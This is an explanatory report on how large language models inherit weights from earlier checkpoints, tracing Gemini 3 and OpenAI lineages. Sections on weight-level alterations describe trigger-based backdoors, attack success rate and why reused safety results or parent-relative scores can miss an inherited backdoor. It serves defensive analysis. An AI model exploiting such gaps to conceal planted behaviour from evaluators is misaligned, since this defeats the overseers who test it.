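# Earlier checkpoints reused as starting weights for later AI models

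## What a model inherits from an earlier checkpoint

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. Together with the architecture (the plan of how they connect), the weights determine what text the model produces for a given input. To set the weights, a training program repeatedly feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint. Developers keep checkpoints partly so they can recover from hardware failures. They also use them as starting points for other models, sometimes long after the release they were made for.

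*Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a hobby-scale project that trained a model of 2.7 billion weights in relay legs, on one graphics processor at a time, and kept a ledger of the relay. Each leg after the first had to start from the weights the previous leg produced. A model's lineage is the chain of checkpoints from which its weights descend.

Models usually go through two kinds of training before release. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. The base model then goes through post-training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning on scored tasks.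 Finally, the developer picks one checkpoint, gives it a product name and releases it, either through a paid service or as a file that anyone can download.

Post-training is separate enough from pretraining that one team can do it on another team's base model. Clark's *ImportAI 449* describes PostTrainBench, a test in which researchers give a coding agent a finished base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on a single processor. The agent may not swap in a different model.

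Weight inheritance means starting a model's training from weights copied from an earlier checkpoint. At the first step, the new model can already do whatever the old one could, including things nobody has checked for. A model that starts from random weights outputs noise at first, and everything it can do by the end comes from the training that follows.

### Forms of reuse

Copied weights are useful only if they keep their meaning. The clearest constraint is the tokenizer, which uses a fixed list to split text into numbered tokens. Row 5,000 of a model's first table of weights represents the token numbered 5,000. Under a different tokenizer, that row would represent an unrelated token, and the copied knowledge would be meaningless. The architecture also constrains copying, but less strictly, because developers have found ways to enlarge it, shrink it and duplicate parts of it.

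| Form of reuse | Copied from the old model | New | Has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining (more large-scale training on general data) | All weights | Data and training schedule | Architecture and tokenizer |
| New post-training on an old base | All weights of the base model | Example answers, preference judgements, reinforcement-learning tasks | Architecture and tokenizer |
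| Enlargement | All weights | Extra units or layers, set so that they barely affect the output at first | Input format for the old weights; the model's behaviour at the moment of copying |
| Upcycling (turning an ordinary dense model into a mixture of experts) | Most weights once, some blocks several times over as parallel "experts" | The router that sends each token to a few experts | Tokenizer and the width of the copied layers |
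| Merging | An arithmetic combination of several checkpoints | Only the mixing proportions | Architecture and tokenizer, identical in all parents, which usually share an ancestor |
| Pruning a large model into a small one | The layers or units that the developer keeps | Further training to repair the damage | Tokenizer and general design; the size shrinks |

A developer can still change the inherited vocabulary to some degree, for instance by appending rows for a few new tokens to the embedding table and leaving the old rows unchanged.

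Distillation differs from reusing a checkpoint, although the resulting models can look much the same from outside. A developer trains a student model on text that a teacher model has written, or on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token. The student learns from the teacher only through these outputs and receives none of its weights, so it can differ in size and architecture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts training on data from stronger laboratories' models among the main ways for a developer with little computing power to keep up.

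Reusing training data, like distillation, copies no weights. If a laboratory trains two models on a corpus that contains a poisoned document, the second model learns the poison from the data, not from the first model. This makes lineages harder to reconstruct, because two models with the same verbal habits may share a teacher or a corpus but no weights. A model can also inherit through both weights and distillation, since a pruned model keeps some of the larger original's weights and is often repaired by distillation from it.

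### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The best-documented early case of large-scale weight inheritance is OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. OpenAI began training it in June 2018, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that during those ten months the game's publisher kept releasing new versions, while the team kept adding parts of the game it had left out at first and revising the network and the training process. A change came roughly every two weeks, and restarting after each one would have been prohibitively slow and expensive. The team moved to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG, which was possible only because it carried the old agent over. In its own account, OpenAI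 also explains that by the summer of 2018 it had already used the vast majority of the project's compute on this one model, and training it for longer was the only way left to scale up.

The team called its method surgery. It rests on an idea from *Net2Net* (2015), by Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens: enlarge a network so that the bigger one starts out computing exactly the same function as the smaller. To widen a layer, one duplicates some of its units and splits their outgoing weights among the copies. If a unit with activation $h$ feeds the next layer through a weight $w$, two copies with weight $w/2$ each contribute

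$$\tfrac{w}{2}h + \tfrac{w}{2}h = wh,$$

and the next layer receives what it received before. To deepen the network, one inserts a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged. That trick depends on the kind of unit. It works for rectified linear units, as *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes, and fails for the older sigmoid and tanh units.

OpenAI's usual variant gave the new units random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Write $y$ for the old activations, $r$ for the new random ones, and $W_2$ and $B_2$ for the weights and offsets of the next layer. Then

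$$\hat z = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} y \\ r \end{bmatrix} + B_2 = W_2\,y + B_2 = z.$$

The additions have no effect until further training adjusts them. The network grew this way from 43 million to 158 million weights. Most of that growth came in one step in August 2018, when the team doubled the recurrent layer that serves as the agent's memory. The team could not make the enlarged network's outputs exactly match the old one's in that step, because setting the new weights to zero would have left the new units permanently identical to one another. It instead used random values small enough not to harm the agent's play. The team handled changes to the game's rules differently, introducing them in a rising share of the practice games where possible.

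For architectural changes in their Dota project, Berner and colleagues aimed for $\hat\pi(o) = \pi(o)$ for all $o$, where $\pi$ is the old policy, $\hat\pi$ the new one and $o$ any observation. An enlarged network that meets this standard matches the old one even on inputs that no tester tried. Exact enlargement therefore preserves any hidden behaviour in full, and only later training can weaken it.

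After the match OpenAI ran the comparison that makes the case so useful. It trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final version of the game, the code and the network. The unit of compute in the paper is the petaflop/s-day, a million billion operations per second kept up for a day. OpenAI Five had used 770±50 of these by the day of the match. Rerun used 150±5, about a fifth, over two months, and then won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped it. (The paper's main text ends the run on 12 June 2019 and its appendix on 12 July; only the later date fits two months.)

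Rerun copied no weights, but it used a finished codebase, a settled environment and a training schedule simplified by ten months of trial and error. The team had none of these in June 2018, so Rerun doesn't show that OpenAI should have started fresh all along. Berner and colleagues give what they call a naive estimate that restarting after each of twenty major surgeries would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. They also advise taking OpenAI Five's compute figure "with a large grain of salt", because it is unclear how much abandoned work it should include. The compute figures for both OpenAI Five and Rerun leave out the machines that played the practice games, and the processors they include made up only about 30% of the cost.

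Still, the inherited model levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, the model trained from scratch. The experiment doesn't show why, because Rerun also had the better schedule. Repeatedly building on old weights may reduce a model's quality, which gives a laboratory a reason unrelated to security to start over occasionally.

### What a fresh start costs in 2026

The choice between reusing a checkpoint and training from scratch depends partly on the cost of training, which varies with the kind of model wanted. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database and finds that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as at the time of GPT-4 in 2023, though the estimates are substantially uncertain.

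Training a new model to match an older one gets cheaper every year. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), the researcher Andrej Karpathy reports that he can beat GPT-2 on a composite of 22 tests for about 73 dollars of computing. The original cost 43,000 dollars seven years earlier, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* claims a further two- to threefold reduction in training time without changing the final architecture or tokenizer. The model reads neighbouring tokens in bags for the first 20 to 40% of the run.

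The boldest figures come from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, using about one fiftieth of the compute, at a cost of roughly $500,000. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, beat every open base model Magic tested. Magic estimates that matching that result with DeepSeek's recipe would cost more than $100 million.

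Magic makes these claims based on its own tests, which measure how well a base model predicts unseen text, including some of Magic's private code, rather than how a finished product performs. The advantage varies widely with the test and the competing model. On step-by-step mathematics, Magic puts it at 127 times against DeepSeek V4 Pro but 15 times against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The $100 million figure is extrapolated from a fitted curve.

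Mirendil, a start-up founded by former Anthropic researchers, makes a looser promise. It is building AI to do an AI researcher's work, from designing experiments to running the next round of training. The Next Web (2026) sums up the pitch as compressing months of laboratory work into days. The pitch comes from a company seeking investment. Sophia Chen reports in *Mirendil’s $1 Billion Series A* that Mirendil announced a billion-dollar funding round on 12 November 2026.

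Prices of this kind also cover only the last run. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu point out that a developer first uses compute on trial runs, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Their evidence includes the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Magic's half a million dollars likewise covers one run at the end of a long effort, after early attempts that "kept blowing up". Rerun also needed few resources because it came at the end of a long effort.

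If even part of Magic's claim holds up, saving money becomes a weaker motive for reusing old weights, but saving time is still a reason to do it. Rerun took two months, and the team had eight days before the match with OG.

### Alterations, triggers and attack success rate

A weight-level alteration is an unauthorised change to a checkpoint's weights, made either by training the model or by editing the weights directly. The troublesome kind affects the model's behaviour only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger.

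Take a harmless invented case. A cooking assistant behaves normally, except that whenever a request contains the word "marmalade" it ends the recipe with a rhyming couplet. The word is the trigger and the couplet is the planted behaviour. A tester sends 200 requests that contain the word and finds a couplet in 188 of the answers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears:

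$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{188}{200} = 94\%.$$

The tester also has to send requests without the trigger word, because a model that always rhymes would score just as high without having a trigger. If another team then builds a new model from this checkpoint and the tester repeats the count, a result of 90% would mean that the new model kept almost all of the alteration. If unaltered models rhyme about 1% of the time by chance, a result of 1% would mean that the alteration is gone, at least for this trigger in these wordings.

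One might expect any large amount of further training to wash such a thing out. The arithmetic of training gives no such guarantee. In its plainest form, a run that starts from copied weights $\theta_0$ ends after $T$ steps at

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the direction in which the error on batch $t$ grows fastest and $\eta$ is the size of a step. The copied weights are still in the sum, alteration included. If no batch contains the word "marmalade", none of the $g_t$ registers the couplet as an error, and training can remove it only as a side effect of learning something else. Side effects can be large, of course, and the formula does not say how large.

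In OpenAI Five, training failed to clear an accidental leftover from an abandoned trial. Early on, the team tried varying how selflessly the five heroes played, decided that it did not help, and switched the variation off. Surgery could not easily remove weights, so a block of 128 numbers from the trial stayed in the network and fed it a constant signal. Later, a team member debugging a failed surgery replaced the block with zeros, and the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the version that still had the block. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the reward it was maximising was about the same either way. They do not know why zero is special. A single case from a game-playing network is thin evidence about planted behaviour in language models, but it is consistent with the idea that training corrects what its objective measures.

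How much this matters in practice depends on how often developers, especially the frontier laboratories, reuse one model's weights to start the next, and on what survives each form of reuse. Developers have disclosed some of this reuse, but outsiders have to infer the rest because, as Magic remarks, the base models behind Claude, Gemini and GPT are not openly available. Researchers can test what survives by planting a harmless alteration in a checkpoint, reusing the checkpoint in a known way, and measuring the attack success rate before and after.

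## Google's Gemini 3 models: five declared steps from one base

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a model card for each Gemini model. This short document describes the model's uses, limits and test results. The Gemini 3 cards also disclose part of each model's ancestry, in a line headed "Model dependencies". The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro, the first of the series, "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Each later card in the series names a predecessor.

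The denial most naturally means that Google trained Gemini 3 Pro from scratch. The model is a mixture of experts, and "modification" would cover enlarging an older Gemini or copying a dense one into its experts. Gemini 3 Pro may still have learned from the outputs of older models, since Google DeepMind lists AI-generated data among the training material.

The first declared step came a month later with 3 Flash, in Google's cheaper Flash line. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes it as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". For each later Flash model, Google DeepMind names the previous one as the parent: 3 Flash for 3.5 Flash (*Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, 2026), 3.5 Flash for 3.6 Flash (*Gemini 3.6 Flash*, 2026), 3.6 Flash for 3.7 Flash (*Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026), and 3.7 Flash for 3.8 Flash (*Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026).

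Two branches start directly from Gemini 3 Pro. One is Gemini 3.1 Pro, its successor at the top of the range (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, 2026). The other is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model for bulk work such as translation (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, 2026). The table lists the chain and both branches by date, using the publication or update dates on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page.

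| Model | Date of card | Declared parent | Knowledge cutoff given | Dangerous-capability results relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | None | January 2025 | Its own |
| 3 Flash | 17 Dec 2025 | 3 Pro | None; refers to 3 Pro | 3 Pro's |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 3 Pro | None; refers to 3 Pro | Its own |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 Mar 2026 | 3 Pro | None; refers to 3 Pro | 3.1 Pro's |
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 3 Flash | None; refers to 3 Flash | 3.1 Pro's, plus cyber tests of its own |
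| 3.6 Flash | 21 Jul 2026 | 3.5 Flash | March 2026 | 3.1 Pro's, plus cyber tests of its own |
| 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 3.6 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | Its own |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 Sep 2026 | 3.7 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | 3.7 Flash's |

A third branch starts further down, at 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind (2026) gives that model as the parent of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which reasons about space, time and physical objects. The Robotics-ER 2 card appeared on 30 July, nine days after the card for 3.6 Flash. Google can therefore declare a model as a parent after releasing that model's successor.

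The index lists seven more cards with Gemini 3 names, including 3.1 Flash Image (26 February 2026) and several audio models. The names show that these models belong to the family but don't identify a parent model.

### What "based on" can mean

The best argument for reading "based on" as "started from the weights of" comes from the 3 Pro card. Under the heading where other cards name a parent model, Google DeepMind wrote that 3 Pro was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. If the heading is meant for disclosing modifications and fine-tunes, then a model whose card names a parent there is a modification or fine-tune of that parent.

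But Google DeepMind uses the phrase "based on Gemini 3 Pro" too loosely for it to be read as a precise technical claim. The 3.1 Pro model card uses it under architecture, training data, hardware and software, each time referring readers to the older card. Under hardware, the phrase can't refer to weights. Some of the text also looks pasted, since the 3 Flash card's training data entry refers to the data "for Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different product.

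The prices are further evidence against the literal reading. Google charges $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for 3.1 Flash-Lite, and $2 and $12 for 3.1 Pro, eight times as much for both. Yet Google declares the same parent for both models, in the same words. Prices reflect commercial strategy as well as running costs, but an eightfold gap makes it hard to believe that Flash-Lite runs all or nearly all of 3 Pro's network.

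If Flash-Lite is much smaller than 3 Pro, "based on" could fairly describe several ways of making it. Google could have pruned 3 Pro, keeping some of its weights, or distilled it into a small new network, keeping none. Google could also have pretrained a small network from scratch, reusing only 3 Pro's data and general design.

It is also unclear whether 3 Flash reused any of 3 Pro's weights. Google DeepMind writes that 3 Flash builds on 3 Pro's "reasoning foundation" and calls 3 Flash the less capable model, but both statements could be true either way.

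The later steps look different because they go from one Flash model to the next. Google charges $1.50 per million input tokens for both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, but cut the price per million output tokens from $9 to $7.50. It then priced 3.7 Flash the same as 3.6 Flash, including a temporary discount. Stable prices are weak evidence that Google kept training the same network, because they are equally consistent with a new network of the same size.

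Even where Google did copy weights, the cards don't specify which checkpoint it used. A developer can continue training the released, post-trained model or return to the base model and post-train it again. This choice can determine whether an alteration to the weights carries over. An alteration introduced during pretraining is in both checkpoints, so the new model inherits it either way, but one introduced during 3.6 Flash's post-training would reach 3.7 Flash only if Google started from a checkpoint saved after that point.

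### Two knowledge dates in one model

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. For 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gives January 2025. The 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash cards give no date. Each refers to an earlier card, and the references lead back to the list of limitations that includes the January 2025 date. For 3.6 Flash, the cutoff moves to March 2026, fourteen months later. Google DeepMind repeats March 2026 in the 3.7 and 3.8 Flash cards but warns that in some domains the models' knowledge may be "limited to January 2025", in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family.

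This is the best evidence in the cards for continued training. If old weights were trained further on newer material in selected fields, the model's knowledge of other fields would stop at the earlier model's cutoff. A model pretrained from random weights on a newly collected corpus would also know less about the last months the corpus covers, since people keep writing about events long after they happen. But there is no obvious reason its knowledge of whole domains would stop at the cutoff of a model released the previous year.

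The new cutoff first appears in the card for 3.6 Flash, and the warning first appears in the next card, for 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind says 3.7 Flash is based on 3.6 Flash, so 3.6 Flash's knowledge was probably just as patchy and Google left the warning out of its card. If so, Google updated the model's knowledge once, between 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, and the next two releases inherited that knowledge.

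Google could also have produced a model with two knowledge cutoff dates without copying weights from an earlier one. It could have kept its corpus from January 2025, added newer documents in some fields, and pretrained a new network on the mixture. Or it could have distilled a teacher whose knowledge stopped in January 2025 into a student, then trained the student on newer data.

The release schedule makes these alternatives less plausible for the last two steps. Google published the 3.7 Flash card 23 days after the one for 3.6 Flash, and the 3.8 Flash card 20 days after that. Release dates don't show when training began, and a company with Google's hardware could run three pretraining jobs side by side, but it would have little obvious reason to do so for three models in one product line with the same cutoff month. Fresh post-training on shared weights is a simpler explanation for 3.7 and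 3.8 Flash, and probably the right one. Continued pretraining is plausible for the step from 3.5 to 3.6 Flash, but there is less evidence for it. The knowledge dates don't help with the step from Pro to Flash, because a shared corpus would produce the same cutoff whether or not the models shared weights.

The cards also don't describe the new data. For training data, the 3.8 Flash card refers to the 3.7 Flash card, which refers to the 3.6 Flash card, and so on back to 3 Pro. Google last updated the 3 Pro description on 18 November 2025, so it cannot cover text written in early 2026, and new material must have been added at some point before 3.6 Flash. Anyone tracing an alteration would have to consider that material as a possible source, as well as the inherited weights.

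### How many models a change in 3 Pro could have reached

If someone had altered 3 Pro's weights, the change could have reached eight other models: the five later models on the chain, plus 3.1 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite and Robotics-ER 2. This assumes that the change was made early enough to be in every checkpoint Google later reused, and that every declared step copied weights.

If Google copied no weights from 3 Pro to 3 Flash, six of those eight models no longer count, because the rest of the chain and the robotics model all descend through 3 Flash. That leaves 3.1 Pro and 3.1 Flash-Lite. If Google also made Flash-Lite without copying weights, which is consistent with its price, only 3.1 Pro remains. The count is therefore eight, two or one, depending on which steps copied weights, and Google describes those steps in identical words.

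If 3 Flash did not start from 3 Pro's weights, the Flash models would be protected from changes made in 3 Pro, but a change made in 3 Flash could still have reached 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash and Robotics-ER 2. The evidence that weights were copied is also better for these models, at least the later ones.

If every step copied weights, at least eight models carry 3 Pro's weights. The seven other cards with Gemini 3 names cover 13 more models, since some audio cards describe several. If all of those also carry 3 Pro's weights, the total rises to 21. These are counts of models that a change to 3 Pro could reach. Experiments would be needed to show how much of the change would still work after several rounds of training.

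Distillation complicates the lower counts slightly. The student model is never trained on the planted behaviour if the trigger is rare and none of the developer's chosen inputs contains it. But if the alteration also affects ordinary answers, the student can learn it without inheriting any weights.

### Safety results that pass from model to model

Google reuses test results as well as models. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tests for dangerous capabilities in five domains: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; and misalignment. The misalignment tests measure how well a model can act stealthily and recognise its own situation. In each domain, Google DeepMind sets a critical capability level, meant to mark a risk of severe harm, and a lower alert threshold for early warning.

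Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical level. It did pass the alert threshold for cyberattacks, solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older test set, though it solved none of the 13 in a newer set from end to end. A month later, Google DeepMind did not repeat all the tests for 3 Flash. It reasoned that 3 Flash was less capable than 3 Pro and so would not reach the critical levels either.

Google DeepMind explains its general rule, which it calls a "safety buffer", in the 3.1 Pro card. If a frontier model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the corresponding critical level. It tests again at fixed intervals, or earlier if it detects a large jump in capability.

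Using a stronger related model's test results to predict a new model's capabilities is reasonable, because tests are expensive and a weaker model rarely manages what a stronger relative cannot. The argument is weaker when the new model is better at related work. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, 3.6 Flash scored 63.9% against 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind still relied on 3.1 Pro's results, saying that 3.6 Flash showed no material gain in the framework's domains, which include machine-learning research. That may be right, since the framework uses its own tests and sets high thresholds, but readers have to take it on trust.

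The case of 3.8 Flash is less comfortable still. Its parent, 3.7 Flash, had a full evaluation and reached the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and weapons information, though not the critical levels. The buffer rule in the 3.1 Pro card starts from a model *below* the alert threshold, so it would not cover 3.8 Flash in those two domains. Google DeepMind relies instead on unspecified "assessments" that found no meaningful new capabilities. (It had revised the framework in April 2026, so the rule may also have changed.)

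None of this reasoning applies to hidden alterations. Models can be roughly ranked by capability, so an upper bound on a strong model is evidence about a weaker one. Planted behaviour doesn't follow that ranking, because someone can alter a small model to contain a trigger that a larger one lacks.

For 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind relied mainly on the results for 3.1 Pro, the strongest related model available. But 3.1 Pro is not an ancestor of either model, because it branches off from 3 Pro while they descend through 3 Flash. If someone had altered 3 Flash and the change had passed to 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, the tests on 3.1 Pro would have missed it, because 3.1 Pro never contained the change.

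Testing each model directly would be of limited help, because the framework's tests measure whether a model can do something dangerous when evaluators try hard to get it to. An alteration that changes a model's behavior on a rare input need not make it better at anything. The cooking assistant that rhymes at the word "marmalade" would score like the unaltered model on every cyber challenge that didn't contain the word.

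Chance is unlikely to supply the trigger. If a trigger occurs in a share $p$ of ordinary test prompts and a tester sends $n$ independent prompts, the probability that none contains it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For an invented trigger that turns up once in a million prompts, 10,000 tests miss it about 99% of the time.

Google DeepMind runs some tests afresh on every model. Specialist teams probe each one by hand, and automated tests check how often it breaks content rules, how it refuses, and whether it refuses too much. These tests measure behaviour, so they come closer to measuring what an alteration would affect. They are also sensitive enough to detect ordinary drift. For example, 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than 3.7 Flash on safety in languages other than English.

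The cards report these automated scores as differences from an earlier model, however, usually the declared parent. If $s$ is the share of test prompts on which a model breaks the rules, the published figure is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{parent}}.$$

A fault that parent and child share equally cancels out in $\Delta$, so a fully inherited alteration would leave $\Delta$ near zero even if the test set contained a trigger. Google DeepMind staff review the flagged answers by hand and could still spot the alteration, but nobody could find it from the published comparison.

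### Gemini 4 and the end of the chain

Google's Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced the first model of the next generation on 30 September 2026, and the index dates its card 13 October. In a post also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi writes that Google presents Argon as a new frontier model. He mentions no declared parent, but his summary of the 14-page card is brief, so the card may still contain a dependency line. The phrase "new frontier model" is also weaker than the explicit denial that Google DeepMind gave for 3 Pro, since a developer could describe a heavily retrained old checkpoint that way.

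The knowledge cutoffs are also inconclusive. According to thezvi, Argon's cutoff is March 2026, with a warning that knowledge in some domains may be older. That closely matches 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. Shared weights would explain the match, but so would shared training data, which would be natural for two product lines at one company. thezvi also judges Argon to be much stronger than 3.8 Flash, which is consistent with a fresh start but doesn't establish one.

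Google did not reuse an older model's safety results for Argon. It reported a significant step up in capability and could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also contains an alignment assessment that covers cheating, overreach and exploiting the literal wording of a task. Such tests examine what a model tends to do, so they are better suited to finding altered behaviour than tests of what it can do, but they too depend on the inputs testers try.

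Three more Gemini 4 models followed in November. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* describes Carbon as the model for the hardest projects, Hydrogen as the fast one and Neon as the one in between. The only suggestion that one was built from another comes from Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026), which describes Neon as "adapted directly from Carbon" and gives no source. Carbon came out on 10 November and Neon on 18 November. The short gap is consistent with shared weights, but an unsourced phrase in a news article is weak evidence that Neon was built from Carbon.

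## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: lineages inferred from outside

Google names a parent for most of its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI publishes no such list for its GPT models, so outsiders have tried to infer their lineage from prices, dates, interviews and leaks. Most think OpenAI kept building on the base model behind GPT-4o (May 2024) for at least a year and a half, but they disagree about which release replaced it.

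### The rival accounts

The most quoted claim comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In *TPUv7*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run "that was broadly deployed for a new frontier model" since GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 doesn't contradict this claim. It was a new and much larger base model, but OpenAI released it only as a research preview and by April 2025 was already planning to withdraw it from its API. The small models that OpenAI pretrained in the meantime don't contradict the claim either, because it covers only full-scale runs.

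Patel and colleagues give no source for the claim, which they made in passing in an article arguing that Google's chips had passed a test OpenAI was still failing. The article was published on 28 November 2025, about two weeks before GPT-5.2 came out, so it can't establish anything about that model or later ones.

The sentence also doesn't identify the weights that OpenAI used for its later models. According to *刚刚，OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SemiAnalysis takes a stronger view and believes that the reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series all rest on base models of the GPT-4o generation. The article adds that OpenAI has never confirmed this.

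Other analysts accept that account up to GPT-5.1 but think OpenAI then changed bases twice. In their view, GPT-5.2 introduced a new and probably larger base, which OpenAI reused for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 introduced a still larger one. They expected GPT-5.6 to reuse the GPT-5.5 base. They also think OpenAI first releases a new base with just enough reinforcement learning to beat the previous model, then adds more in each later release until the next base is ready. Sceptics reply that the GPT-4o line continued through GPT-5.4 and that GPT-5.5 was the first real replacement.

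Some of the disagreement is about what to call a new base. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and written before GPT-5 came out, treats GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 as three separate bases. It allows that OpenAI might update an old base by pretraining it further on fresh internet data, but would call the result effectively a new base. That label is misleading for tracing an alteration, because the updated model still starts from the old weights.

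### What OpenAI staff said about GPT-4.1

People often claim online that OpenAI has confirmed that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share a base. The claim comes from a podcast recorded for the launch of GPT-4.1, Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025). In it, Michelle Pokrass, who led a post-training team at OpenAI, said that the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, and the next one up, GPT-4.1 mini, were both new pretraining runs, while the full-size GPT-4.1 was "a new mid train". Mid-training takes an existing model and continues its pretraining on newer or more carefully chosen data, before post-training.

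Pokrass did not name that model. When a host asked whether GPT-4.1 had roughly the same architecture as GPT-4o, she answered that OpenAI already served somewhat different checkpoints through different parts of its API. TubeGraph, a site that summarises videos, gives the same account from a second interview with her, in which the standard model received a "mid-train" or freshness update and the two small ones received new pretraining. OpenAI staff have therefore confirmed that GPT-4.1 reused an older base, but it is an inference that the base was GPT-4o's.

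It is a good inference, though. Pokrass described GPT-4.1 as much smaller than GPT-4.5, which makes GPT-4.5 an unlikely parent. The original GPT-4 is also unlikely, because GPT-4.1 uses the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o.

Experimental evidence also links GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) describes giving a model a preference for a particular animal, having it write lists of numbers, and training a second model on those numbers. The preference did not transfer between most pairs of different models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each picked it up from the other's numbers. The paper attributes this to a shared starting point, citing an interview with Pokrass. The transfer was measured independently of her remark, and a shared base is the simplest explanation for it.

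### Cutoffs, prices, tokenizers and scores

AI Futures Project infers lineage from knowledge cutoffs and prices. It argues that a reasoning model is very unlikely to come from a base with a different cutoff, and that models with similar prices are probably similar in size. From this evidence, it guesses that o1 was a post-trained GPT-4o. It thinks the o3 that OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 was also a post-trained GPT-4o, while the o3 released in April 2025 came from GPT-4.1.

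A later knowledge cutoff does not necessarily mean a new base model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and its *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives GPT-4.1 a "refreshed knowledge cutoff of June 2024". If GPT-4.1 was built from GPT-4o, its cutoff moved past GPT-4o's release date without a new base. Continued pretraining could also fully explain why OpenAI lists GPT-5.2's cutoff as 31 August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's. An unchanged cutoff is somewhat better evidence of reuse. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 have the same listed cutoff date as GPT-5.2, though training separate models on the same corpus would also produce that match.

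Outside analysts have extended the same idea by asking models when various people died and plotting accuracy against the month of death. The shape of the curve is more informative than where it ends. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all dip for deaths in late 2023 and then do better on early 2024, as expected if the original pretraining data ended around the dip and mid-training supplied the later data. GPT-5.2 has no dip in late 2023 but does very badly on deaths from mid-2024 to mid-2025. This is the best evidence that GPT-5.2 has a different base from GPT-5.1.

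This evidence is still far from proof. Post-training affects whether a model refuses to answer, guesses, or wrongly states that someone who recently died is still alive. Analysts assign GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 to the same base, but only GPT-5.4's curve has a peak in early 2025. OpenAI may have repeated or extended the mid-training between releases.

Price is a clue to a model's size because producing each token requires moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, so on the same hardware a larger model is slower and costs more to run. GPT-5.2 costs $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, 40% more than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 costs $2.50 and $15, and GPT-5.5 costs exactly twice as much as GPT-5.4. The doubling may indicate a change of base model, but the smaller increases are hard to interpret. For example, GPT-5.4 also accepts more than twice as much text at once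 as GPT-5.2, which could explain its higher price without a change of base model.

Price is only a rough guide to a model's size. GPT-4.5's output tokens cost about 15 times as much as GPT-4o's, but AI Futures Project infers that the model is only about five times as large and suspects that OpenAI added an extra markup to discourage use. Hardware costs can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia processors just because it could credibly threaten to buy Google's chips.

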